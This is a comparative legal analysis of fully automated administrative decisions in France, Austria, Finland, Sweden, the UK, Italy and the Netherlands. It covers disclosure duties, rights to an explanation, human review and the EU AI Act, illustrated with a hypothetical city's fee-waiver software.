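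In decision 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020, the Conseil upheld the exemption with the reservation that, after each admissions round, every institution must publish the criteria it applied and the extent to which it used algorithms. The Conseil also stressed that a university may not decide on an application solely by algorithm, because the committee and then the head of the institution must assess the applicant's merits. That requirement comes from the rules on university admissions and does not withdraw the general permission of 2018.

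It is doubtful whether the committees can do this. The Defender of Rights reports that in 2018 the law degree at Paris I alone received 14,777 applications, which the committee had about a month to consider. Ten people working on nothing else for 20 eight-hour days would have had six and a half minutes per application. A senator reported in 2019 that at Paris Descartes, the algorithm's first ranking eliminated a large share of the files. Parcoursup's ethics committee disagrees that the rankings are automatic, describing the tools as ordinary spreadsheets that set the order in which committees look at the files. The ministry's version, which about half of all programmes used in 2019, has a compulsory column for a qualitative mark, but a mark in that column is weak evidence that somebody read the file.

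If a committee simply adopts the spreadsheet's result for the lower half of its list, the resulting refusals are fully automated. Joissains remarked in 2018 that there is no reason to protect the secrecy of "non-existent deliberations". Under the 2018 decision, a university may not make fully automated decisions with an algorithm whose workings it keeps secret.

The choice of formula also strongly affects which applicants are selected. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective political science school, compares each applicant's marks with the class average, which disadvantages schools that inflate their marks, and it gives extra weight to scholarship holders. The Defender of Rights compares the applicants the school considered admissible in 2023 with those the ministry's tool would have selected. Scholarship holders made up 12% under the school's formula and 5% under the ministry's, and pupils from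 schools in a programme for widening access made up 19% and 3%. Both formulas can be explained and neither revises itself, so both satisfy the French rule, which leaves the choice between them to the institution.

### School places and undisclosed algorithms

Affelnet, the system that allocates pupils to upper secondary schools, calculates points from families' preferences, pupils' marks and other criteria. Officially it only assists the regional education authority, which decides with the help of a commission. In 2021 the system rejected all of one girl's choices. Her parents asked for the data and discovered that her entire school record appeared as "0.000".

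The Defender of Rights investigated and concluded that nobody had considered the case. The authority said that a zero could mean that a pupil had been exempt or absent, but it could not produce an opinion from the commission or any other evidence that the commission had been involved. The Defender infers from this one complaint that Affelnet decisions may be fully automated on a massive scale. One case cannot establish how many decisions are fully automated, but it is strong evidence about the procedure, because anyone who had opened the file would have seen the zero.

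Joissains proposed voiding any algorithmic decision that did not mention the algorithm, and Parliament applied this sanction to fully automated decisions under article 47. If an education authority wrongly believes that its officials make the decisions with only the algorithm's help, and so leaves out the notice, a court that finds the decisions were fully automated can treat them as void, even if the points were correct.

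According to the Defender of Rights, this is the only sanction for breaching the disclosure duties in the code. Authorities with more than 50 staff must publish the rules of their main algorithms, but observers quoted in the report say authorities have largely not complied since 2016. Staff often fail to recognise a request for an explanation when a citizen does not cite the right article. Even correct explanations tend to be too technical for the people who receive them. The Defender recommends penalties for failing to publish and a right to an explanation for all decisions that involve an algorithm.

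The Defender also wants binding criteria for what counts as human intervention. If none are adopted, the report suggests a test by the legal scholar Liane Huttner, under which a decision counts as fully automated if the algorithm's output is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision alone. Affelnet's allocations would probably meet this test, and so would a refusal letter drafted by a language model. Authorities could no longer avoid this classification by adding an official's signature. However, the test would also cover decisions where an official carefully checks every draft, and it would extend the ban on using sensitive data to much of the welfare system. This may be why the Defender offers it only as a fallback.

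### The family benefits score

The most important recent dispute concerns the family benefits fund, CNAF, which scores households to select those it will check for errors and fraud. A coalition of organisations has challenged the system before the Conseil d'État. La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the challenge, announced in January 2026 that ten more organisations had joined the case (*CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm*, 2026). The group says that an internal CNAF study from 2025 acknowledged discriminatory effects, and it wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the CJEU. It said the written phase was due to close at the end of January.

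CNAF's software shows how a system can change without revising itself. In the minutes of an October ethics committee meeting, CNAF (2025) explained that pre-filled income declarations had made a second model necessary. The old and new models were to run side by side from January 2026 to March 2027, with the new one gradually given more weight. A household's score could therefore change from one month to the next even if its circumstances did not. This is not self-revision, because CNAF had set the timetable. The minutes also show that a scoring model can yield a usable explanation, for example that households that twice reported figures €150 lower than the pre-filled ones were 2.9 times as likely to be among those selected.

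The score may not count as a decision, since it only leads to a check, but the Defender of Rights thinks the SCHUFA judgment makes that open to question. If it does count, secrecy becomes CNAF's main difficulty. The commission on access to administrative documents had let CNAF withhold the current model's variables and coefficients so that fraudsters could not exploit them. Under the 2018 decision, an authority may not decide solely by an algorithm whose workings it cannot disclose. CNAF could reply that the Conseil referred only to an algorithm's principles, which CNAF can describe without revealing the coefficients.

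CNAF published the source code of its new model on 15 January 2026. Five days later, CNAF was still defending the secrecy of the current code in its written submissions, as La Quadrature du Net (2026) pointed out to the court. Publication also did not help with the contested decision, which dated from when the previous model was in use. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that it asked for that older version on 28 January and had not yet received an answer. An authority that regularly replaces its models therefore has to archive each version and record when it was in use, or it will be unable to explain its earlier decisions.

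## Finding a law that permits full automation

An authority needs a law that permits it to fully automate a decision, because Article 22 of the GDPR otherwise forbids this. Most such laws cover a single field, such as tax or broadcasting fees. On 23 September 2026 the Austrian National Council, the lower house of parliament, passed a law that covers most of the administration. It adds a section 18a to the General Administrative Procedure Act (*Allgemeines Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, AVG). Under this section, authorities may use fixed rules or AI. Unlike Germany's section 35a, it does not exclude discretionary decisions.

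The government submitted the bill in June as the *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz 1991 und das Verwaltungsstrafgesetz 1991 geändert werden* (Parlament Österreich). The law as passed, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, matches the bill on the main points. The version in the Federal Law Gazette is authoritative for the exact wording.

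### The 1987 ruling on computer-made decisions

Before section 18a, the AVG required a human official to approve every written decision, even those a machine produced in large numbers. Special statutes made exceptions, such as those for taxes and the broadcasting contribution, but there was no general exception.

This requirement came from an ordinary statute, and the constitution had not demanded it for decades. In 1987 the Constitutional Court upheld provisions on what were then called "computer decisions". According to Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, the government's explanatory notes to the bill, the court held that the constitution prescribes no particular form for an administrative decision. The decision needs no signature or identifiable official, and it does not have to be traceable to a particular person's thinking. The old German argument that an official measure requires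 an act of human will therefore has no constitutional force in Austria.

The court did require that a decision's text name the responsible authority and that this authority actually make the decision, because people can defend themselves against a decision only if an authority answers for it. The authority must be able to exert a "determining influence" on the automated process. It would be unconstitutional for another body to generate decisions and issue them in the authority's name without its involvement.

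The court referred to its own 1980 ruling to explain what determining influence involves. Under that ruling, a computer's output reflects the authority's will if the responsible official approves the printout, or if the authority approves the program and the program leaves the computer's operators no choices. The second route amounts to full automation. In 2006 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted fully automated tax decisions on this basis and added that a contractor may enter the data and run the program on the authority's behalf.

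All these rulings dealt with programs whose output followed from their code, so an authority that approved the program in effect approved every result it could produce. It is much less clear that approving a trained model amounts to approving all its results.

### Naming a suitable matter

Full automation under section 18a requires a regulation that names the matter. The highest authority in the field normally issues the regulation. This authority is usually a ministry at federal level and the municipal council for a city's own affairs. If the highest authority has not named a matter, the deciding authority may issue a regulation itself. The ministry's draft of March 2026, Parlament Österreich's earlier version of the *Bundesgesetz*, had reserved the power to issue these regulations for the highest authority. Statutes on particular fields can rule out full automation or permit it directly.

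The matter must be suitable in view of the facts, the legal questions and the state of the art. According to the final notes, the simpler the facts and legal questions are, the more likely the matter is to qualify. They give the example of a typical mass procedure that the law largely determines and that an authority can decide from documents or form entries, which will generally qualify. The notes to the draft did not contain this example, but they said the authority was expected to document why it considered a matter suitable. The final notes omit that sentence. Because suitability depends on the state of the art, the range of permitted matters can grow without a vote in parliament.

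Authorities may not fully automate decisions on ordinary administrative appeals or other matters covered by the AVG's part on legal remedies. If a decision rests on health data or another special category of personal data, the processing must meet the stricter conditions of Article 22(4) of the GDPR.

In Austria, a decision that no official approved does not legally come into existence unless a regulation or statute names the matter as one that may be fully automated. Anyone who receives an automated refusal there should therefore look for the regulation first. In Germany, by contrast, an unlawful automated decision still binds the recipient until someone sets it aside.

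This could also affect authorities that think their officials decide. Under the notes, the old approval rule still applies to a machine-written draft if an official checks its content comprehensively and then confirms it. An official who clicks "approve" after 20 seconds has hardly done that. A court could conclude that the decision was fully automated and, if no regulation covered it, that it never existed. This conclusion is not in the notes, but it follows from their definition.

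### Keeping control of the system

Section 18a(4) turns the Constitutional Court's test into a statutory duty. Technical and organisational measures must secure the authority's determining influence, and at a minimum the law requires:

- sufficient technical traceability of the system
- a documented test phase before use, which the deciding authority, another authority competent in the matter or a higher one may carry out
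- the ability to intervene in the process
- continuing checks that ensure the decisions are lawful and allow the authority to correct faulty ones in time

If an authority neglects these duties, its decisions are unlawful but still exist, so the people affected have to object before the deadline.

The government has described the power to intervene as broader than it is in the bill. APA-OTS's *QR-Code statt Zettelwirtschaft* (2026), a press release from Alexander Pröll, state secretary for digitalisation, said the authority must be able to intervene at any time. The March draft required this, but the bill requires only that intervention be possible. According to the notes, the authority can intervene until the process becomes technically irreversible.

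The notes describe continuing checks in which officials examine random samples, but set no minimum. Suppose the invented city decides all 40,000 requests for fee waivers automatically and 1% of the results are wrong. The software would decide about 6,670 requests in two months. Officials would have a 49% chance of finding at least one error if they checked 1% of those requests (67), and an 87% chance if they checked 3% (200). Checking 3% would take 480 hours a year at 24 minutes per file, a tenth of the time that the city's three officials have for files.

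Each decision must carry the authority's electronic signature, its name, the date and a statement that the decision was fully automated. Without the signature, the decision does not come into existence. The authority must also list on its website the matters it automates and provide there the information the GDPR requires about automated decisions, including the logic involved. It may automate only proceedings that begin after it has published the list and this information.

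According to the notes, every automated decision must also come with a plain-language summary. This duty is supposed to be in the last sentence of section 18a(2), but in the bill that sentence deals with sensitive data. Nobody can rely on the duty unless the gazette version contains it.

### What the notes say about discretion

Section 18a mentions neither discretion nor margins of assessment. According to the notes, neither rules out full automation from the outset. The notes cite legal scholars who consider full automation permissible if the administration can fix in advance how it will use its discretion, for example in a regulation or an internal directive. For decisions with a simple structure, the authority could define groups of cases beforehand and program the software accordingly. The notes to the March draft (Parlament Österreich's earlier *Erläuterungen*) contained almost the same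 passage, so the government kept its position on this point.

The requirement of determining influence makes it hard for an authority to argue that it need not fix its choice in advance, even though the notes are not law and only report the scholars' view. If a city tells a language model only to waive the fee "where appropriate", the city has not decided what is appropriate and would struggle to show that the individual results reflect its will.

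Fixing the choice in advance creates the same problem that German lawyers see in guidelines, because some cases do not fit. Austria accepts this risk and relies on the person affected to object. That works for a resident who notices that the software ignored her unusual situation and objects within two weeks. The German rule protects her even if she does nothing, but it prevents the city from automating the many ordinary requests that a guideline fits well.

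### What the notes say about machine learning

The section applies to every kind of software. According to Parlament Österreich's notes, it is enough for a rule-based system that an official, such as the head of the authority, approves its use. With machine learning, factors outside the law may influence the results unnoticed, so the authority must also be able to trace the training data. The test phase must also show that the results depend only on the legal criteria, do not discriminate and reflect the authority's will.

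Traceability is "sufficient" if the authority has enough information, given the current state of explainability, for a well-founded forecast of the system's results. This standard is modest because, according to the notes, a stricter reading would make machine learning practically impossible to use. But an authority might know from testing that its model agrees with experienced officials in 98% of cases and still not know why it refused a particular resident. French law requires an explanation of the individual result, so a model that meets the Austrian standard could still fail the French one.

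The notes are close to the French ruling of 2018 on systems that continue to learn. They state that the authority must "as a rule" exclude a system that develops its own way of producing results. A system adapted to a new law or judgment must be traceable, be approved again by an official and go through another test phase. The words "as a rule" allow exceptions, and Cornelißen points out that the statute itself contains no ban.

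The final notes again keep what the draft's notes said and add two restrictions. Adapting an AI system must meet stricter requirements than adapting a rule-based one. An authority also needs a separate statutory basis to develop its AI further with data from real cases, because this is a new purpose for the data. Without this basis, it could not retrain a model every month on its own decisions, even if it tested each version.

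The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that authorities use to decide on essential public benefits. According to Cornelißen, these duties apply from 2 December 2027.

### The objection that voids the decision

Any party to the proceedings can object to an automated decision within two weeks. The objection (*Vorstellung*) must be in writing and identify the decision, but need not give reasons. It voids the decision retroactively, even if the decision was lawful, and an official must make any new decision. Only the official's decision can be challenged in an administrative court.

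According to the notes, the government did not rely on the ordinary complaint to a court because a complaint needs reasons and a specific request, and the authority may forward it without reconsidering the case. Someone who merely wants a person to decide would have to claim that the decision was unlawful. Some commentators thought that an ordinary complaint would satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, but after SCHUFA the objection is safer because it guarantees human intervention on request.

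Under the new provision, an objection voids the automated decision and an official decides the case again. This has two weaknesses. First, the official is not bound by the earlier result, and the provision does not rule out a worse one. If the software waives €100 of a €300 fee and the resident objects because she hoped for more, she loses the €100 waiver and must wait for a new decision. Second, in a case with several parties, any of them can void a decision that another was happy with.

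The March draft would also have let people opt out of automation beforehand. Applicants could have refused it in their application, and other participants within a week of learning about the proceedings. The government dropped this right in June. People can still get a human decision, but only by objecting after the software has decided. Even then, software may continue to take procedural steps in the same case, such as requesting a missing document. An opt-out could have prevented this. The final notes argue that stronger protection than the objection is hardly possible if automation is to save any work, but they do not explain the change.

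For minor offences, authorities may automate penal orders and anonymous penalties, such as those based on a speed camera photo, but the two-week objection does not apply. A person can instead file the existing objection to a penal order, and an anonymous penalty lapses if nobody pays it within four weeks. In both cases, an official then conducts the ordinary proceedings.

### The two-month power to correct

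The authority, or the one above it, may annul or change an automated decision on its own initiative within two months of issue. It need not establish that the decision was unlawful, but it must interfere with acquired rights as little as possible. The notes compare this power to an emergency brake, since an authority that suspects an error may have affected thousands of cases could hardly examine them all in time.

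The March draft offered two versions of this power. One gave the authority six months to annul or change unlawful decisions, and the other gave it three months to annul any automated decision. The final rule sets a shorter period than either, but lets the authority annul or change a decision without proving that it was unlawful.

The authority also has less than the full two months to act, because it may not use the power while the person can still object. Suppose a faulty update reaches the city's software on 1 March and an official discovers the error on 15 May, after the software has decided about 8,300 requests. The city can no longer use the power on around 1,500 decisions from the first two weeks, because they are more than two months old. Another 1,600 or so, from the last two weeks, are still open to objection, so the city must wait before using the power on them. It can use the power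 immediately only on the 5,200 or so in between. Under an older rule, the city can still correct any decision in a resident's favour at any time.

The resident's waiver is therefore not secure for the first two months. The notes accept this and put correctness before legal certainty.

### The government's case and the critics' case

The government presents the law as a way to free officials from routine work so that they have time for complex cases. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that Pröll gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples in the debate. Muna Duzdar of the Social Democrats (SPÖ) said there that the point was to automate existing data and information, not to have AI examine cases independently. The Austrian Economic Chamber (WKÖ, 2026) welcomed the law as a way to speed up simple, standardised mass procedures.

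Critics object that the law does not contain these limits. According to APA-OTS's report on the committee debate, *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), a ministry representative gave an assurance that AI would not evaluate evidence, and Pröll said that individual building permits were expressly not meant. His later press release called them "expressly excluded". The bill excludes neither the evaluation of evidence by AI nor individual building permits. A court would probably consider an individual building permit unsuitable, but only by interpreting a vague term.

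Michael Schilchegger of the right-wing Freedom Party (FPÖ) wanted the statute itself to name the fields where full automation is allowed and to exclude complex procedures such as those under trade law. He called it "highly dangerous" to let AI issue decisions without a human, because its legal work still contains fabrications. His colleague Markus Tschank objected to authorising AI decisions in advance without clear limits.

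The Greens supported chatbots that help with applications but opposed full automation by AI. In a press release after the committee vote, they complained that nobody had been able to say which AI systems authorities would use, where these would run or who would control them (Grüne, 2026). Agnes Sirkka Prammer feared that AI could not check whether an applicant's claims were plausible, especially as more applicants use AI that may make up facts. Her colleague Süleyman Zorba did not consider the two-week objection a sufficient safeguard and argued that the power to correct undermines legal certainty. The digital rights organisation epicenter.works (2026) argued that humans must keep final responsibility for state decisions.

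Veit Dengler, an independent member, made the most useful suggestion, which was to limit the law to rule-based automation and leave generative AI for further debate. This would have kept most of the benefit the government described, because fee notices and standard subsidies rarely need a language model. It would also have avoided much of the uncertainty about determining influence. But it would not have addressed the objection that ministries and authorities choose which matters to automate.

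The governing coalition of the conservative ÖVP, the SPÖ and the liberal NEOS voted for the law, and the FPÖ and the Greens voted against it.

### Whether section 18a applies yet

APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that the Bundesrat, the upper house, approved the law on 8 October 2026, again without the support of the opposition parties. The law takes effect at the end of the day on which the Federal Law Gazette publishes it, so it was not yet in force on the day of the vote. There was therefore no regulation under section 18a that day, and nobody could yet have challenged the section in the Constitutional Court.

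To rely on section 18a for a later decision, an authority must be able to show that the law was published, that a regulation names the matter, and that the authority posted a notice on its own website before the proceedings began. If any of these is missing, section 18a does not permit the decision, although a special statute might.

Once the law has been published, a third of the members of the National Council can ask the Constitutional Court to review it. The FPÖ and the Greens together have more than a third of the seats. Tschank called the law constitutionally questionable, while Selma Yildirim of the SPÖ said it was constitutional. Given the 1987 ruling, the court seems unlikely to reject full automation as such. Its use with machine learning and the wide choice of matters left to regulations are easier to challenge.

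### The fee waivers in Austria

An Austrian city would first have to check whether the AVG governs its fee, because the Federal Fiscal Code has its own rules for taxes and many municipal charges. Those charges probably include the sewer fee that Pröll's press release used to illustrate the new objection. If the AVG applies, the council could name fee waivers in a regulation and use a decision table, such as one based on income and rent, to fix how it exercises its discretion. The word "may" in the bylaw would not prevent this.

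The city would then have to test the software, perhaps on closed requests, and publish the required notice. It could automate refusals as well as waivers, since section 18a does not distinguish between them.

A resident whose flat has burned down might be refused because the table has no entry for fires. She would have two weeks to object and would not have to mention the fire, although the official would need to know about it to decide well. After the 3% sample, the three officials would have 4,320 hours left a year, enough to spend 24 minutes on each of 10,800 objections. If officials handled every request, they would have only 7.2 minutes for each.

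### Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom

Finland also has a general law, but it keeps individual judgement with officials. Under chapter 8b of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since May 2023, an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The authority determines in advance whether such consideration is required. Unlike Germany's section 35a, the Finnish test depends on whether a case requires individual consideration, not on whether the statute grants discretion. A vague term such as "undue hardship" could therefore rule out full automation even in a bound decision.

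Finnish law requires the software to follow rules that people have drawn up beforehand, which excludes rules that a model has learned from data. A person must be able to request a review free of charge, unless the decision grants what they asked for. A companion law on information management requires the authority to document the rules, monitor quality and make a formal decision before it starts using the system. Under this approach, an official could decide the fee waiver cases that depend on whether a resident suffers undue hardship, and software could calculate and issue the remaining waiver decisions.

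Sweden has the shortest rule. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows decisions to be made by one official, by several jointly, or automatically. Parliament extended this option to municipalities in 2022. The section does not limit automation to bound decisions or particular software, and it does not require a separate regulation for each matter. Authorities must still investigate each case properly, give reasons and correct clearly wrong decisions where they can do so easily, and people can appeal. But the section gives nobody a right to have an official look at the case before the decision. Since the SCHUFA judgment, it is doubtful whether these general duties satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR.

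Unlike the EU GDPR, UK law now generally allows significant decisions to be solely automated, provided that the person receives information about the decision and can comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made this change by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can define this further by regulation. The decision needs an authorising law, or one of a few other grounds, only if it uses special categories of data, such as health data.

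British authorities still need a legal power to make decisions by machine. A statute that gives a decision to a particular official may have to mention computers to permit automation, as section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 does for benefits. Case law on discretion allows an authority to follow a policy but requires it to remain willing to consider exceptions. An authority that relied on software unable to recognise a reason for an exception would probably breach that rule, even if it complied with data protection law.

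### The six countries compared

| Country and rule | Discretionary decisions | Learning systems | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Excluded, as are margins of assessment, unless a special statute provides otherwise | No specific rule | No specific right in section 35a; Article 22 of the GDPR and ordinary remedies apply |
| France, article 47 and the 2018 ruling | Allowed if the authority defines the criteria in advance and considers the particular case | Frozen models allowed if the authority can explain the result; no sole reliance on systems that revise their rules without its approval | An administrative appeal, which software may not decide alone |
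| Austria, section 18a | Allowed in suitable matters; the notes refer to choices fixed in advance | Allowed with traceability and testing; the notes generally rule out autonomous further development | An objection within two weeks voids the decision, and an official must decide anew |
| Finland, chapter 8b | Excluded where the case needs individual consideration, unless an official has assessed that part | Excluded, because people must draw up the rules in advance | A free request for review, unless the decision grants the claim |
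| Sweden, section 28 | Allowed | No specific rule | No specific right in section 28; Article 22 of the GDPR and ordinary remedies apply |
| United Kingdom, Articles 22A to 22D | Allowed by data protection law, but the authority must remain open to exceptions | No specific rule | Human intervention on request |

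## Giving the affected person an explanation and a remedy

When the invented city's software refuses a resident a waiver, she needs to know why before she can say what is wrong with the refusal. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles anyone subject to a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". How much a company or authority had to reveal was unclear until the CJEU ruled on a dispute over a €10 phone contract.

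### What the explanation must contain

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) concerned CK, a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her suggested very good credit, which could hardly explain the refusal.

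The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to disclose more. The company claimed a trade secret, but in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had breached the GDPR. The company still sent CK nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, thought it had already done enough. CK took the city to court. An expert appointed by that court concluded that CK needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

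The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, but it did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because few people could understand either. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. For a credit profile like CK's, the national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. The CJEU's main reason was that people cannot use their rights under Article 22 to state their view and contest a decision if they do not understand it.

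Suppose the city's software waives the fee when a household has less than €800 per person left each month after rent. The refusal letter could tell a resident who lives alone that the software used an income of €1,480 and a rent of €620, which leaves €860. It could add that she would have received the waiver with €61 less income or €61 more rent. If her rent is really €690, she has €790 left and can prove the mistake with her lease. A letter that only said her income was too high would give her no reason to suspect that the software had used the wrong rent.

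The city can find such alternatives for any model, even a neural network, by rerunning the request with different figures, but offering them as the whole explanation would be risky. The CJEU said only that the Vienna court could find them sufficient for this kind of profiling, and the general duty to explain still covers the procedure and its principles. A resident who learns that €61 more rent would have changed the result still does not know whether her postcode also counted against her.

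Administrative law also requires reasons for a discretionary decision. From the €61 figure, the resident can see where the threshold is, but not why the city set it there or why her circumstances did not justify an exception.

A good explanation can arrive too late to be useful. Under the GDPR's right of access, a person has to request the information, and the controller then has one month to answer, or up to three in complex cases. Austria's two-week period for objecting could run out first, so a resident might have to decide whether to object before learning how the software processed her case. An authority can avoid this by including the explanation in the decision letter.

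### Trade secrets

If a company or authority believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, the CJEU requires it to give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which must weigh the interests case by case and decide how much the person may see. Austria's data protection law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule.

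A public authority's contract with its software supplier therefore matters. A city that has no right to obtain the supplier's rules and weights cannot give them to a judge or check whether the explanation it sends to residents is true. CK's case suggests that the risk of a false explanation is real, since the company's account of its own scoring pointed to the opposite result. The CJEU added that the company had to explain the profiling that had actually led to the refusal, including why its result differed from the one it had sent her.

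### When the authority cannot explain

An authority that fails to explain an automated decision breaches the GDPR, so the supervisory authority can order it to comply, and the affected person may be able to claim compensation. National law mostly determines whether the decision itself is invalid. In France, a fully automated decision is void if it does not mention the algorithm. German law is more lenient because an authority can usually supply missing reasons even during court proceedings.

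Italian case law goes furthest in giving the affected person an explanation and a remedy. In 2015 the education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country. It assigned some secondary school teachers from Puglia to subjects and types of school in which they had never worked, in provinces far from home. A few weeks later, colleagues with lower rankings received the local posts that these teachers had wanted. A court in Rome rejected the teachers' claim, but Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, upheld their appeal in *Sentenza n. 2270* (2019).

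The judges thought the law should encourage automation in large, standardised procedures that involve no discretion. But they treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematical form, so the authority must be able to disclose who wrote it, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. It must also explain the legal rule behind the formula in terms that citizens and judges can understand. The ministry could not show how the algorithm had distributed the posts, and the court held that this alone was enough to invalidate the procedure.

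In this case the teachers could also point to results that contradicted the statute, which required the ministry to work through each teacher's preferences in order. The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) dealt with a later round of transfers. The teachers won again because the method was opaque, although nobody had proved individual breaches of that kind. The court held that an authority always has to prove that what its algorithm did was lawful, at least by disclosing the instructions it gave and how the software worked. The ministry had only assumed this. It also could not rely on the supplier's confidentiality, because companies that sell software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it.

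The two judgments differ on discretion. In April the court said that an authority cannot delegate discretion to software and must exercise it when designing the system. The system must then give a definite answer for every case. In December the court saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion. One can reconcile the judgments by saying that software may apply discretion the authority has already exercised, which is close to the French and Austrian position.

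The December judgment also requires a human contribution "capable of checking, validating or refuting" the automated result. The court derives this requirement from Article 22 of the GDPR without discussing that article's exceptions. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the same judgment's approval of procedures in which software leads directly to the final decision. To be safe, an Italian authority should have an official who can review the results, even where a GDPR exception would allow a decision without one.

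Filodiritto's *Law and Policy of the Media in a Comparative Perspective* describes the 2019 rulings as a U-turn from earlier case law, parts of which had been hostile to algorithms. An interim order from 2017 mattered more to the teachers than these rulings did. The court told the ministry to look again for suitable local posts, "beyond computer automatisms", and by the 2018/19 school year the Puglia teachers were working in the type of school they had asked for.

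### What the AI Act adds

The right to an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR covers fully automated decisions. It does not clearly help a resident who was refused by an official who relied on software but still made the decision. The EU's AI Act covers some of these cases.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as currently published by the European Commission, lets a person ask an authority for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the authority based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in public life,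 concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

The Act also tries to give the official a real part in the decision. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the public body using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An official who has 7.2 minutes per file could argue that "support" includes enough time to review each one.

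Article 26 also requires authorities to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. According to a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the notice should state the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and the right to an explanation. Authorities must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is too short for a serious dispute. More than five years passed between the Austrian court's decision for CK and the CJEU's ruling, so an authority should keep the log of a contested case until the case is over.

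| Duty | Who must fulfil it | General starting date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Assign oversight to competent people with authority and support | The authority using the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Tell people that the system is involved in a decision about them | The authority using the system | 2 December 2027 |
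| Explain the system's role and the decision's main elements on request | The authority using the system | 2 August 2026, though probably without effect yet |

The first three duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. It did not postpone the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter of the Act.

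A resident may still be unable to use that right today. The amended transitional rule exempts high-risk systems already in service before December 2027 from the whole Act, apart from its rules on prohibited practices, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The right to an explanation therefore seems to be suspended for these systems too. The wording of the exemption weakens the objection that the legislature would have postponed that right expressly if it had wanted to.

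According to the amending regulation's recitals, the exemption covers later copies of a product if the first copy was lawfully on the market before the deadline and the design has not changed. A city could therefore benefit from the exemption even if it bought its software in 2029, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Whether the city's fee waivers fall under these rules depends on the fee. The relevant entry in Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that authorities use to evaluate eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services". A waiver of home-care charges would probably count, but a waiver of a parking permit fee probably would not. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives unemployment benefit, social housing and home care as examples. It classifies a system as high-risk even if the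 system only recommends a result to a case handler or answers the handler's legal questions about a particular application. A tool that summarises medical reports can avoid this classification if the handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

These examples may change, because the Commission's guidelines on classification were still open for comment when the law firm McCann FitzGerald wrote its *Essential Services Spotlight*. The Act probably doesn't cover a plain decision table, since its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. A resident refused on the basis of such a table would have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

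### SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. A 2014 law allowed authorities to combine 17 categories of data, including employment, debts, housing and benefits. They applied the system to selected, mostly poor neighbourhoods. It produced risk reports on people who seemed worth investigating, and nobody had to tell those people about the reports.

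Civil society organisations found out about the projects partly through freedom of information requests and sued to stop the system. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal.

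It is unclear how many people's data SyRI processed. The plaintiffs wanted the system stopped, so no sum of money was at stake. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that SyRI had not yet caught any fraudsters.

A bar like Germany's on automated discretion would not have covered SyRI, because a risk report was not an administrative decision and officials still had to investigate before anyone lost a benefit. The district court found that a report significantly affected a person's private life, but it left open whether SyRI made automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22, because the law already violated the Convention. After SCHUFA, a court might ask how strongly the investigators relied on the report. It would still be examining the choice of whom to investigate, and few people know at that stage that they have anything to contest.

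### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the affected parents knew what had happened to them, and many appealed. For more than a decade, the tax authority stopped parents' benefits and demanded the money back, often because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of the nearly 70,000 parents who applied as victims, and had promised each victim at least €30,000.

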